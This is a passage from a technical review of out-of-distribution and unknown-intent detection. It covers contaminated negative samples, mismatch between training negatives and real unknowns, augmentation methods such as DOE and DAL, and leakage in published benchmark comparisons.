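6. Train the same (K+1)-way classifier on each set, and report AUROC and accuracy separately for near and far unknowns.

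This gives 32 sets of negatives. With ten random choices of intents, the experiment would need 320 training runs. Xu and colleagues report that training a BERT classifier takes about half an hour on one graphics card, so the experiment would take roughly a week on similar hardware. Interpolated negatives have no wording to rewrite, so they would need a separate comparison with the same numbers of examples.

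The most informative comparison would be between a classifier trained with 300 negative requests from 15 far intents and one trained with 300 from three near intents, both tested on near unknowns. If the far set did better, variety would matter more than closeness even where closeness should help most. If the near set did better on both measures, developers with a small budget should spend it on requests from their own domain. If it did better only on accuracy, the near negatives would mainly have moved the boundary, which a developer can do more easily by changing a threshold.

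## What happens when some negatives belong to a known class

The closer a negative is to the known classes, the more likely it is to belong to one of them. Contamination, the presence of such examples among the negatives, trains the classifier to reject inputs it should label. For example, if reworded reports of a lost card are labelled "none of these", the bank's assistant learns to reject reports from customers who have lost their cards.

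### How known examples get in

A developer can compare an external corpus's categories with the known classes, but a category's name doesn't describe everything in it. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) re-sorts image collections that researchers had treated as entirely unknown to CIFAR classifiers. Moving the categories shared with CIFAR to the known side was not enough, because many images under unrelated labels also showed known categories. Similarly, a question about a stolen bank card might appear under "travel" in a question-answering corpus.

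Interpolated negatives can fall in either parent's class or in a third, but people can't check this by reading a vector. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the blends readable by training a small network to convert blended BERT vectors into inputs for Llama 3, which then wrote a matching sentence. They used questions from TREC, sorted into six broad types. An equal blend of a question about where a battle took place and one about the name for a newborn kangaroo became a question of the second parent's type, about a four-legged animal. A blend weighted 90% towards a question about a state's motto and 10% towards one about Elvis Presley's age became "What is the motto of the United States air force?", which they assigned to a third type.

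Kong and colleagues conclude that such collisions are widespread in text. Their evidence is weaker for interpolated negatives, because Llama 3 had learned to turn vectors into ordinary questions and may do so even when a vector lies far from the vector of any real question. GPT-4o also had to sort each colliding sentence into one of the six types, with no option for none of them.

An image experiment in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) suggests that blends of two classes rarely land in a third. The experiment measured the squared distance from each blend of CIFAR-100 vectors to the nearest real vector of a third class in the same batch. The average was about 0.46 for all five mixing methods, and the paper suggests that most blends fall in the empty space between classes. However, the measure leaves out the two parent classes, where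 blends with very uneven weights are most likely to land.

Generated negatives are the easiest to check, because people can read them. Xu and colleagues did this for Novelty Prompting, in which one model names new categories and another writes examples of them. They sorted the names for all four datasets and the texts for AGNews:

| What they checked | New category | Known category | Implausible |
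|---|---|---|---|
| Names, AGNews | 81.7% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| Names, Emotion | 83.9% | 11.1% | 5.1% |
| Names, TACRED | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Names, TREC-10 | 40.0% | 52.2% | 7.8% |
| Texts, AGNews | 41.3% | 50.5% | 8.2% |

On AGNews, most of the contamination entered when GPT-J wrote the texts. For example, when science and technology was the hidden class, GPT-J generated a story for the name "technology" about Yahoo Japan buying a majority stake in another company, which belongs to the known business class. On TREC-10, contamination also came from the names themselves, because the classes are so broad that a name can sound new and still fall inside one of them. The class "entity", for instance, covers any object or event.

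### How the balance of labels shifts

With one class hidden, TREC-10 has about 2,800 training questions, and Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 negatives for it. Nobody counted how many of these negatives belonged to known classes. If half did, as on AGNews, 50,000 generated questions from known classes would have the wrong target and the 2,800 real ones would have the right one, so only 5.3% of the targets for known-class questions (2,800 / 52,800) would be correct.

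If every example counts equally and the impure negatives are a random sample of known questions, an ideal (K+1)-way classifier gives each known question a 94.7% probability of "none of these". It rejects everything once the impure negatives outnumber the training examples. Impure negatives do less harm with outlier exposure. With four known classes, the ideal output is 29.0% (0.053 + 0.947/4) for the correct class and 23.7% for each of the others. The correct class still has the highest probability, but small errors in training can easily reverse a lead of five points.

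An ideal detector would still rank inputs correctly. Let π be the impure share of the negatives, p the density of known inputs and u the density of the pure negatives. The ratio that the detector estimates is then

q/p = π + (1 − π) · u/p

This rises whenever u/p rises, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. But real contamination is rarely even across classes. If a generator's negatives include many business stories but few sports stories, the classifier will score real business news as more "unknown" than sports news.

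Balanced batches reduce the problem but probably don't remove it. With 40 known examples and 40 negatives in each batch, as in Xu and colleagues' contrastive training, there would be about 20 wrong targets against 40 right ones. Under outlier exposure, the ideal output for the correct class would then be 75%. But over 5,000 such steps, the network trains on each known question about 71 times and each negative only twice. It can memorise the 2,800 known training questions, while the 50,000 impure negatives cover many more ways of asking about the same things. A new question may therefore be closer to an impure negative than to any known training question.

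### The damage to accuracy

When Xu and colleagues used the generated negatives with outlier exposure, accuracy on TREC-10's known classes fell from 96.6% to 71.3%. With the same loss, accuracy was 96.6% using Wikipedia text and 96.4% using real examples of the hidden class, so the generated text must have caused the drop. Detection also got slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 76.6% without negatives to 74.2%. On the other three datasets, which have more training data, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

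To check that TREC-10 wasn't a special case, the team cut down the AGNews training set while keeping 100,000 negatives. With 30 training examples, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about 35 points compared with ordinary training, and with 300 the drop was still more than 25 points. Below 3,000 examples, outlier exposure was also worse at detecting unknown news than a classifier trained without negatives. The team then varied the number of negatives on TREC-10, and both accuracy and AUROC began to fall at around 100 negatives. Generating more negatives to cover more unknowns can therefore make the classifier worse.

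Generated text also differs from real text in other ways, so the team ran a controlled test. They took real questions from the hidden TREC-10 class as negatives and replaced a growing share of them with held-out questions from the known classes. As that share grew, accuracy fell with outlier exposure but stayed stable with the contrastive confidence loss. This is the best evidence that contamination itself lowers accuracy, although the test covers only the smallest of the four datasets.

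The contrastive loss probably preserves accuracy because it compares examples in pairs. If the network can't distinguish an impure negative from a known example, each will have the higher confidence about half the time. Lowering the negative's confidence and raising the known example's then roughly cancel out, whereas outlier exposure pushes every impure negative towards equal probabilities. With the full set of generated negatives, accuracy on TREC-10 was 96.4% under the contrastive loss. On the reduced AGNews sets, accuracy stayed within ten points of ordinary training, and the gap disappeared at 1,000 training examples.

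### Too many interpolated negatives

Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drop with interpolated negatives. They trained on Banking with 75% of the intents known, using 100 known examples and 100 external negatives per batch, and varied the number of interpolated negatives from zero to 5,000. Accuracy was similar over a wide range around their default of 400 but dropped sharply at 5,000. They hypothesise that some of the interpolated negatives fell within known classes.

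This is plausible because a fifth of the blends take at least 90% of their value from one parent. That is about 80 blends per batch at the default setting and 1,000 at the highest, compared with 100 real known examples.

But the same change raised the share of negatives in each batch from 83% to 98%, which would push a classifier towards predicting "unknown" even if no blend collided with a known class. Zhan and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations. Replacing the extra 4,600 blends with external sentences would keep the imbalance and remove the collisions, so a drop of the same size would count against their hypothesis.

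### What the remedies cost

Filtering by name is easy, but it can't remove examples that the generator wrote about the wrong category. Only 3.3% of the AGNews names belonged to known classes, so even a perfect name filter would have left most of the contamination in place.

A classifier can check whether a negative example belongs to a known class. For ordinary mixup, *GenLabel* (2022) reports that leaving out blends of two classes that fall among examples of a third raised accuracy on several real datasets. Guo and colleagues avoid these collisions during training with two additional networks, one that proposes mixing weights and another that learns to recognise blends that land among real examples. Both methods look for collisions with real data, so they are limited by the known examples the developer has.

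Kong and colleagues had a language model read and label each reconstructed sentence, which turns blends that belong to a known class into additional training data for the known classes. This needs a language model call for every example. A developer who wants to keep the new categories as negatives would also have to let the model answer "none". Many models rarely give that answer, so the filter would discard many good negatives.

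Soft labels don't solve the problem for blends. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, a single label from the language model gave higher accuracy than a label split between the parents, whatever the mixing ratio, because the blended sentences often belonged wholly to one class. Xu and colleagues tried label smoothing, which needs no negatives and moves a tenth of each known example's target to the other classes. It raised AUROC on TREC-10 from 76.6% to 80.5% but lowered it on the other three datasets, and the average fell from 71.1% to 67.4%.

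The contrastive loss preserves accuracy on the known classes, but a classifier trained with it learns less from good negatives. The difference was largest on TACRED, where real examples of the hidden relations gave an AUROC of 63.1% with the contrastive loss and 89.0% with outlier exposure. Even with contaminated negatives, outlier exposure detected unknowns better on AGNews (85.5% against 82.6%), and its accuracy on the known classes was only half a point lower than with ordinary training. A developer with a large training set may reasonably accept that drop in accuracy.

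Another remedy is to treat the external data as unlabelled and sort it during training. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this with CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny-ImageNet, which includes some CIFAR-10 categories, as the external set:

1. Train on the labelled images alone for 30 epochs, then record how strongly the network recognises each of them, using the energy score.
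2. Add an external image to the known data if its score is higher than those of 90% of the labelled images, and give it the class that the network predicts.
3. Use the image as a negative if its score is below those of 70% of the labelled images.
4. Discard everything in between, and repeat the sorting in every epoch.
5. Train a new network on the final selection.

Of the selected negatives, 92.9% really were unknown, compared with 89.8% for an earlier method that sorts every image as either known or unknown. Of the images added to the known data, 80% were correctly placed, compared with 14% for the earlier method. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the system wrongly accepted 13.06% of unknown ones, or 20.49% without the discard group. An ordinary classifier accepted 46.03%, and outlier exposure on the unsorted images accepted 50.53%, so contaminated negatives were slightly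 worse than none in this comparison.

The purity figures imply that about 6,400 of the 90,700 negatives were images from known classes. These did little harm alongside 50,000 labelled images, but TREC-10 may have had 18 impure negatives for every training question. The method requires a second round of training and discards many useful examples of both kinds. It also needs a network that already recognises the known classes well, which is hard to achieve with a few examples per intent.

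### Doubtful negatives and difficult ones

Using the network's own scores to discard every doubtful negative can remove useful examples along with contamination. For example, a reworded report of a lost card and a request to order a card for a child may both receive scores typical of known requests. The first is contamination because it belongs to a known class, but the second is the kind of negative that the classifier needs.

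Chen, Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in *ATOM* (2020), using (K+1)-way image classifiers. In each epoch, they scored 400,000 random web images with the current network and sorted them from most to least similar to the known data. They then skipped some of the most similar ones and trained on the next 100,000. The table shows the share of unknown images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones.

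| Share skipped | House numbers known | CIFAR-10 known | CIFAR-100 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 12.5% | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 25% | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 75% | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The web images didn't overlap with the house numbers, so the most similar negatives were the best, and skipping any of them made detection worse. The collection did contain near-duplicates of CIFAR images, so skipping the most similar eighth helped on CIFAR. Skipping more than that mostly threw away useful negatives. When Chen and colleagues switched to a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none was best for all three known datasets.

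The right amount to skip therefore depends on how contaminated the collection is, which a developer usually doesn't know. Chen and colleagues used a separate set of web images to choose 50% for CIFAR-100, which scored about five points below the best setting in the table. They also prove that skipping can work in a simplified model, where known inputs form a single round cluster and the useful negatives surround it at a greater distance. In that model, distance from the centre separates contamination from useful negatives, but it wouldn't if unknown requests lay among the known ones.

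On Tiny-ImageNet, when the sorting method kept only negatives that looked stranger than every labelled image, the share of unknown images wrongly accepted rose from 13.06% to 49.07%, about as bad as using no negatives. A looser rule, which counted any image scoring below half of the labelled ones as a negative, raised the share only to 14.19%. With little contamination and plenty of labelled data, keeping doubtful negatives was much safer than removing them all.

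Someone who knows the bank's intents can tell the lost-card report from the request for a child's card by reading them. Checking 100,000 negatives by hand would be impractical, but 1,000 were enough in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and a person could check that many.

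## Whether training carries over to unknowns unlike the negatives

Even hand-checked negatives can differ from the unknown inputs that users later send. For example, a bank might train its assistant to reject requests for mortgages and insurance, then receive questions about cryptocurrency and complaints meant for another company. This difference is called mismatch. Some mismatch is unavoidable, so the value of training with negatives depends on how well the classifier also learns to reject unknowns unlike them.

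### Shortcuts and gaps

Mismatch can cause errors in two ways. The network may learn a shortcut, which is a feature such as length, punctuation or a text generator's style that marks these particular negatives but has nothing to do with their category. Or the unknowns may lie in a gap where the training set has neither known examples nor negatives, like the inputs at −6 in the one-dimensional example.

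A shortcut can mislead even an ideal detector. Suppose the negatives are general-knowledge questions, 99% of which end in a question mark, while only 1% of known requests do. Suppose also that 90% of known requests, but only 10% of negatives, contain a word for a supported service, such as "card". If the two features are independent within each group and the groups have equal weight, the detector multiplies the two density ratios:

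| Message | Ratio from punctuation | Ratio from service word | Product | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to apply for a mortgage." | 1/99 | 9 | 1/11 | 8% |
| "Can you help, I lost my card?" | 99 | 1/9 | 11 | 92% |

The detector misclassifies both messages, but it would be 99% accurate on held-out examples from the same two sources, so an ordinary validation test wouldn't reveal the problem. Deleting every question mark before training would raise the probability of rejecting the mortgage request to 90% and lower the probability of rejecting the lost-card report to 10%.

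When a classifier fails to recognise unknowns unlike its negatives, developers have to add negatives of a new kind or keep a separate rule that rejects unfamiliar inputs. Editing the training text doesn't fix the failure.

### Where training failed to carry over

The noise-distorted images that Hendrycks and colleagues tried without success differed from known images only in their noise, so a classifier could separate the two almost entirely by detecting noise. Their unprocessed external text had less obvious distinguishing cues, but it also produced weaker detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for either result, so the size of the effect is unclear.

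Li and colleagues tested transfer to new categories more directly. They trained an image network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third output for unknowns that used cups and skyscrapers as negatives. They then tested it on the other 96 classes of CIFAR-100. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice.

To explain the pattern, the researchers used BERT's vectors to measure how similar each test class was to the four training classes. Bottles and cans resemble cups, whereas hamsters and mice are closer to the known classes. The measure is rough, because the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" as a piece of computer equipment, although the photographs show animals. The result still makes sense without this measure, because a network can separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers by learning what small animals look like,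 and hamsters share those features.

This test is extreme, with only two known classes and two kinds of negatives. A network that had to distinguish 77 banking intents from hundreds of other topics would need many more features. But it could easily make the same error, for example if the negatives were mortgage requests and a customer asked to order a card for a child.

### Where training carried over

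The house-number classifier clearly succeeded in learning from web photographs to reject icons and emojis. It also learned to reject photographed letters, which look much more like digits. With the threshold set to reject 95% of the letters, the share of digits it wrongly rejected fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. However, house numbers are an easy case, because ten digits vary much less than most sets of categories and the classifier had about 600,000 training images of them.

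The same method gave less consistent results for a classifier of 200 kinds of object. Training with varied photographs as negatives cut false alarms from 79.4% to almost zero when the unknowns were computer-generated blobs, but only from 51.7% to 49.0% when they were random pixels that each took one of two extreme values.

Some apparent failures of this kind may come from the score rather than the training. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the object classifier on another type of random noise, its AUROC was 76.5% using the top probability and 97.1% using a score that compares all 200 probabilities with the uniform distribution. The network had therefore learned to respond differently to noise, but its top probability did not reflect much of the difference.

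A similar contrast appeared with language models, which assign probabilities to text instead of sorting it into classes. Two models were trained on newspaper text, with Wikipedia as the source of negatives. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unknown blog posts, training with negatives cut the word-level model's false alarm rate from 50.8% to 0.08%. The character-level model's rate stayed at 100%, although its AUROC rose from 68.9% to 79.2%.

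The word model may have succeeded partly by using a formatting cue that blog posts happened to share with Wikipedia, since Hendrycks and colleagues describe removing differences in format only for the character model. If so, the cue would have improved the test result but wouldn't help the model recognise unknown text formatted like the newspaper.

Abbas and colleagues tested transfer with generated text. They used online comments as the known data and trained three detectors. The first detector's negatives were imitations of statements about minorities, the second's also included maths problems, and the third's added Python problems. The second detector had not been trained on code, but it rejected every real Python problem when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the comments. A detector trained on real statements and maths problems did equally well.

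An ordinary classifier accepted most of the Python problems, so they were not easy to reject. But maths and programming problems both set a task and give a worked solution, often with numbers and symbols, and neither reads like an online comment. The transfer from maths to code may therefore resemble the transfer from cups to bottles. It is good evidence that developers needn't anticipate every far unknown, but much weaker evidence about unsupported requests that resemble supported ones.

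### The cost to known classes in unfamiliar conditions

The effects of training with negatives can also extend to known classes, reducing accuracy when their images differ from the training images. Outlier exposure, with ImageNet photographs of other categories as negatives, lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier by more than 10% under such conditions. The test sets were STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain images from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur and other changes.

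Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training a network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. Some of the loss might occur because the negatives came from ImageNet, as did STL-10 and much of CINIC-10, so the network could have learned to treat the look of ImageNet photographs as a sign of an unknown class. That wouldn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are altered versions of CIFAR-10 images.

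They also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found almost none after fine-tuning and a small improvement when they trained with negatives from the start. The two teams used different negatives and networks, so the size of the loss probably depends on the setup. Testing only on ordinary data could miss most of it, though, because the larger losses appeared under unfamiliar conditions.

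For a bank, the equivalent would be a lost-card report written in slang or full of typos. A separate binary detector would not change which intent the classifier chose, but it could still reject the message before the customer received the classifier's answer. Li and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether a system should handle such changes or flag them, and most intent detectors should handle them.

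### Training on altered negatives

Two image papers from 2023 try to reduce mismatch by altering the negatives during training and concentrating on the versions the network handles worst. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) does this by changing the network's weights. A unit with weight 2 turns an input of 3 into 6. Raising the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6, the same as keeping the weight at 2 and raising the input to 3.3. Changing the weights in every layer can therefore have the same effect as a complicated transformation of the negatives.

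Their method, called DOE, minimises

loss on known examples + λ · max over ‖P‖ ≤ 1 of [L(W + αP) − min over W′ of L(W′ + αP)]

L is the outlier exposure loss on the negatives, W is the list of weights, P is a change to them, and α sets the size of the change. The expression in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the network does on the transformed negatives than the best possible network would. Using regret instead of the loss keeps training from concentrating on transformed negatives that no network could handle. In practice, each training step estimates the regret from the size of a gradient, changes the weights in the direction that increases the regret, and then trains the network with the change in place.

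Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough known examples and negatives, the trained network comes close to the lowest achievable value of this worst-case objective. The guarantee covers only the transformations that a weight change within the limit can produce. They extend it to real unknowns by assuming that these transformations cover many of the unknowns met in use. Nobody can check that assumption for requests customers haven't yet sent. The objective also has no term to keep the transformed negatives outside the known classes, so it could create contamination.

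Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the limit as a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into another. Their method, DAL, minimises the loss on known examples plus λ times the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the negatives. With high probability, the trained network then satisfies

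loss in use ≤ lowest worst-case loss within ρ + λ · C · max(d − ρ, 0) + a term that shrinks with more examples

Here d is the distance from the negatives to the real unknowns, and C limits how quickly the loss can change as an input moves. The middle term is zero if the unknowns lie within ρ of the negatives. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far d exceeds ρ.

A larger ρ isn't always better, because it also raises the first term. In the one-dimensional example, the negatives are centred on 4 and the unknowns on −6, so d is 10. A radius of 10 would include the unknowns, but a radius of 4 already includes the known inputs, which are centred on 0. The radius limits only the average movement, so even with a radius of 2, the method could move half the negatives by 4 and place them among the known inputs. In feature spaces with many dimensions, there are more paths that avoid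 the known classes, but the trade-off remains.

DAL moves each negative's feature vector, rather than its image, in ten steps towards values that increase the loss, with a penalty for distance, and trains the network on the result. The distance in the guarantee is therefore measured in a space that changes during training. No one knows d before deployment, so developers can't use the formula to tell whether their system is safe.

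Both papers compare their methods with outlier exposure. The table shows the average share of unknown images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones. The DOE experiments took their negatives from Tiny ImageNet, and the DAL experiments from the 80 million web images.

| Experiments | Known images | Outlier exposure | DOE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE paper | CIFAR-10 | 12.41% | 5.15% | – |
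| DOE paper | CIFAR-100 | 45.68% | 25.38% | – |
| DAL paper | CIFAR-10 | 4.67% | 3.97% | 2.68% |
| DAL paper | CIFAR-100 | 43.14% | 40.95% | 29.68% |

DOE also reduced the error from 73.80% to 59.83% with ImageNet as the known data. But its advantage on CIFAR-100 was 20 points in its own paper and about two in the DAL paper. The papers share a lead author, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. They used different negatives, and DOE's result may depend heavily on the negatives or on its settings.

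In the DOE paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, random changes to the weights also helped, and the best of them reduced the error to 32.50%. Searching for the worst change therefore accounts for only about a third of the improvement over outlier exposure. DOE scores inputs by their largest logit instead of their top probability, but Wang and colleagues report that it still did better when both methods used the same score. Two conventional methods that stay within the range of the existing negatives had errors of 42.85% and 46.93%, so going beyond that range seems to matter. Random noise also brought most of the gain in Bai and colleagues' intent detectors, which work on text.

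DAL's improvement on CIFAR-100 varied greatly with the kind of unknown. The error on house numbers fell by 27 points, from 46.73% to 19.35%, but the error on one collection of scene photographs fell by only five, from 54.30% to 49.35%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as near unknowns, the error fell from 29.40% to 25.45%. Altering the negatives can thus help a classifier detect unknowns unlike them, but it still misses many, and neither paper tested this on text.

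### Tests before deployment

Developers can estimate how well training carries over by reserving one kind of unknown for the final test. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) point out that the outliers used in training may differ from those the detector meets in use. They propose using three datasets. Developers fit the detector using known data and one set of outliers, then test it on a different set of outliers.

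*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) describes training and testing on different parts of the same outlier dataset as common but overly optimistic. One of its tests divides the unknown images into 14 groups by dataset and body part, uses three to develop the detector and tests it on the other 11. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, supplies separate unknowns for tuning settings and for choosing which saved version of a network to keep.

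Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using random noise and unknowns made by altering known images, for example by averaging two pictures or shuffling 16 patches of one. They used other unknowns for the final test, though some of these were also random noise. The DOE and DAL teams instead tuned their settings on held-back known images and negatives. This is a weak way to choose ρ, which is supposed to account for the mismatch between negatives and unknowns, because the held-back negatives come from the same source as the training negatives.

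A bank could run a similar test on its assistant:

1. Sort the available unsupported requests into kinds, such as banking products it doesn't offer, requests meant for other businesses, and small talk.
2. Set one kind aside before choosing the negatives, prompts, loss weights or threshold.
3. Train the detector and measure how many of the requests set aside it rejects.
4. Repeat the process with each kind, and look at the worst result as well as the average.

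With 100 requests of one kind and a rejection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points. If the bank changes the design because of the result, that kind of request is no longer an independent test.

A detector that scores well on a new kind of unknown may still fail on some examples of that kind. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) searches for natural variations of unknown images that a detector wrongly accepts. It examined more than 13 detectors, at least seven of which look equally good on the usual test because they separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers almost perfectly. The search exposed weaknesses that ordinary test sets miss. For text, developers could have a language model repeatedly reword unsupported requests, then check by hand that the versions the detector accepts are still unsupported.

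Developers can check separately for shortcuts by training a small classifier to distinguish the negatives from the known requests using only length, punctuation and capitalisation. An AUROC well above 50% means that a shortcut is available, but not necessarily that the main network uses it. To test whether it does, they can rewrite known requests in the form of the negatives and count how many the detector rejects.

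The final test should also include requests from known categories that contain slang and typing errors. Otherwise, a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unfamiliar.

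## What the published comparisons can and cannot show

A published test covers only some of the inputs a deployed system would receive, and its designers choose where the unknown ones come from. That choice can determine which kind of negative sample appears to work best.

### The source of the unknown inputs

Hiding some of a dataset's classes produces unknown inputs that are mostly close to the known classes. When 25% of CLINC150's intents are known, a hidden intent shares its domain with 3.6 known intents on average, and about 99% of hidden intents share theirs with at least one. This kind of test suits interpolated negatives, which also lie close to the known classes. Unknown inputs taken from other datasets are mostly far from the known classes, so tests that use them suit external negatives.

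Suppose a detector trained with interpolated negatives catches 85% of near unknowns and 80% of far ones, while one trained with external text catches 60% and 99%. Which detector scores higher on a mixed test then depends on the proportions of near and far unknowns.

*DROID* uses mixed tests of this kind, adding CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, including those of Banking and StackOverflow. These queries are mostly far from the known intents. They make up 34% of Banking's unknown inputs when 25% of its intents are known, and 61% when 75% are known, because fewer hidden intents remain. The detector trained with interpolated negatives would score 83% against the other detector's 73% on the first test, and 82% against 84% on the second.

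The added queries can also inflate a score. With 75% of the Banking intents known, *DROID* has an F1 of 91.2% on the unknown class. If it caught all 1,200 added queries and wrongly rejected 100 of the 2,320 known requests, that score would mean it caught only 69% of the requests from hidden banking intents, and its F1 on those alone would be 76%.

The competing methods in that comparison may not have been tested on the added queries. Three of them rejected almost nothing on StackOverflow with five topics known, and their average F1 on the known topics was 40% to 42%. Such methods would get that score on the usual test set of 1,500 known and 4,500 unknown titles if they labelled every known title correctly and spread their errors evenly across the known topics. Adding 1,200 unknown queries would lower the score to about 35% to 37%. If the baselines did run on the usual test set, part of the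 system's lead on Banking and StackOverflow comes from its being tested on an easier set.

### How information about the test can reach training

External negatives can include examples of the test's unknown classes. Zhan and colleagues used Banking queries as negatives for CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known. On average, about 11 of CLINC150's 15 banking intents were then unknown, so some of the negatives were probably real examples of those intents.

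An encoder can also learn from unknown classes without labels. One of the two encoders in *DROID* first trains on unlabelled CLINC150 queries. This training happens only once, but the known intents change with each of ten random seeds, so in some runs the encoder must have trained on queries from intents that the test treated as unknown. A bank could reasonably do the same with its customer logs, but the competing methods had no such text.

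Prompts can give a detector information about the test data more directly. Abbas and colleagues named the kind of text in the test, such as film reviews, in their prompts. They also trained a separate detector for each pairing of known and unknown data, and refined several prompt templates in preliminary experiments before fixing a format for each task. The detectors trained without negative samples had no comparable information.

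A developer who knows that the unknown inputs will be film reviews could download real ones from another dataset. Abbas and colleagues didn't test this easier alternative. Their test on Python problems after training on maths problems is fairer, because none of the negative samples were made to resemble Python problems.

Xu and colleagues instead deleted the hidden class's name from the suggested categories to keep it out of training. They consider this strict, because correctly guessing a future category is legitimate and desirable. But the deletion was incomplete, since "technology" remained among the suggestions when "science and technology" was hidden.

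Researchers can also choose settings by looking at test results. *DROID* tried 50 to 4,000 external negatives and 50 to 16,000 interpolated ones, and chose 500 of each because that gave the most stable performance across the datasets. It does not say whether performance was measured on validation or test data. The validation set contained known requests and 221 open-domain questions but no hidden intents, so it could not have shown which setting worked best on near unknowns.

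The validation set also conflicts with the claim that the system tunes its rejection threshold only on known data, because the 221 questions helped set the threshold of 0.7. The method therefore needs negatives for validation as well as training, although using them this way doesn't leak the test unknowns.

Choosing settings on the test set can create an apparent gain even when every setting is equally good. If measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Many recent improvements on these datasets are no larger than 1.5 points.

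### When the negatives resemble the test

Overlap can arise even when nobody tunes on the test. Wang and colleagues' 2024 comparison of image detectors applied outlier exposure with 300,000 random web images, a common choice for small benchmarks. They then replaced these with YFCC15M, a much larger collection of web photographs, and repeated the comparison on larger datasets, where they also tried scene photographs from the Places collection.

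The table gives AUROC, with the largest logit as the score. The first row is an average over six tests, and the second is an average over four. Each of the last four rows averages the results on an easy and a hard set of unseen categories, where the hard ones are more similar to the known classes.

| Known data | Unknown inputs | No negatives | Random web images | YFCC15M | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
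| CIFAR-10 | Other datasets | 94.4% | 98.6% | 97.6% | – |
| Parts of small datasets | Unseen categories | 90.3% | 93.6% | 88.6% | – |
| ImageNet | Unseen categories | 77.7% | – | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Birds | Unseen species | 83.8% | – | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| Cars | Unseen models | 88.1% | – | 77.7% | 84.9% |
| Aircraft | Unseen models | 86.6% | – | 70.4% | 83.8% |

On the small benchmarks, changing the negatives preserved most of the gain on far unknowns but turned the gain on unseen categories into a loss. On the larger ones, outlier exposure helped only when ImageNet was the known data and the negatives came from Places. In the other seven large-scale comparisons, it did up to 16 points worse than training without negatives.

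To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured how far the test unknowns were from the negatives. For each unknown image, they averaged the distances from its feature vector to its nearest neighbours among the negatives, then averaged these figures over the dataset. Detection was worse where the distance was greater, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. In the examples they inspected from small benchmarks, the training images nearest to a test unknown came from the set of random web images, but on the large benchmarks they often did not.

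They conclude that the success of outlier exposure on small benchmarks depends largely on negatives that resemble the test unknowns. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the large tests also use different networks and finer categories. The results from changing the negatives while keeping the small tests fixed are stronger evidence, and they support the conclusion for unseen categories. For far unknowns, YFCC15M worked nearly as well as the random images, so a close match mattered less.

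Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on intents at this scale. Zhan and colleagues came closest when they compared three external sources of negatives. Accuracy hardly changed between the sources, but their classifiers were also trained on interpolated negatives, which may have made the choice of source matter less.

### Recent scores on intent datasets

The next table lists recent macro-F1 scores on CLINC150, Banking and StackOverflow, calculated over the known classes and the unknown one. "Best baseline" is the highest score in each setting among nine earlier methods that Zou and colleagues reran on one platform. None of the nine uses external, interpolated or generated negatives. EliDecide is Zou and colleagues' own system. The *DROID* scores combine the paper's separate figures for known and unknown classes. A dagger marks results that are not comparable with the others.

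| Dataset | System | Encoder | Negatives | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Best baseline | BERT | None | 82.1% | 86.6% | 89.6% |
| CLINC150 | EliDecide | BERT | Interpolated | 84.5% | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| CLINC150 | *DROID* † | Two encoders, one adapted to CLINC150 | Interpolated and external | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Banking | Best baseline | BERT | None | 77.3% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
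| Banking | EliDecide | BERT | Interpolated | 77.8% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| Banking | *DROID* † | As above | Interpolated and external | 85.6% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| StackOverflow | Best baseline | BERT | None | 83.4% | 86.8% | 87.6% |
| StackOverflow | EliDecide | BERT | Interpolated | 84.4% | 87.1% | 88.0% |
| StackOverflow | *DROID* † | As above | Interpolated and external | 89.3% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Six benchmarks | UnLLM † | Large language model | Known text with its label withheld | – | – | – |

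UnLLM's row has no scores because the abstract by Chen and colleagues gives only a ranking. *DROID* uses the usual test set for CLINC150, but not for Banking or StackOverflow. However, its encoder for CLINC150 had been trained on that dataset's unlabelled queries.

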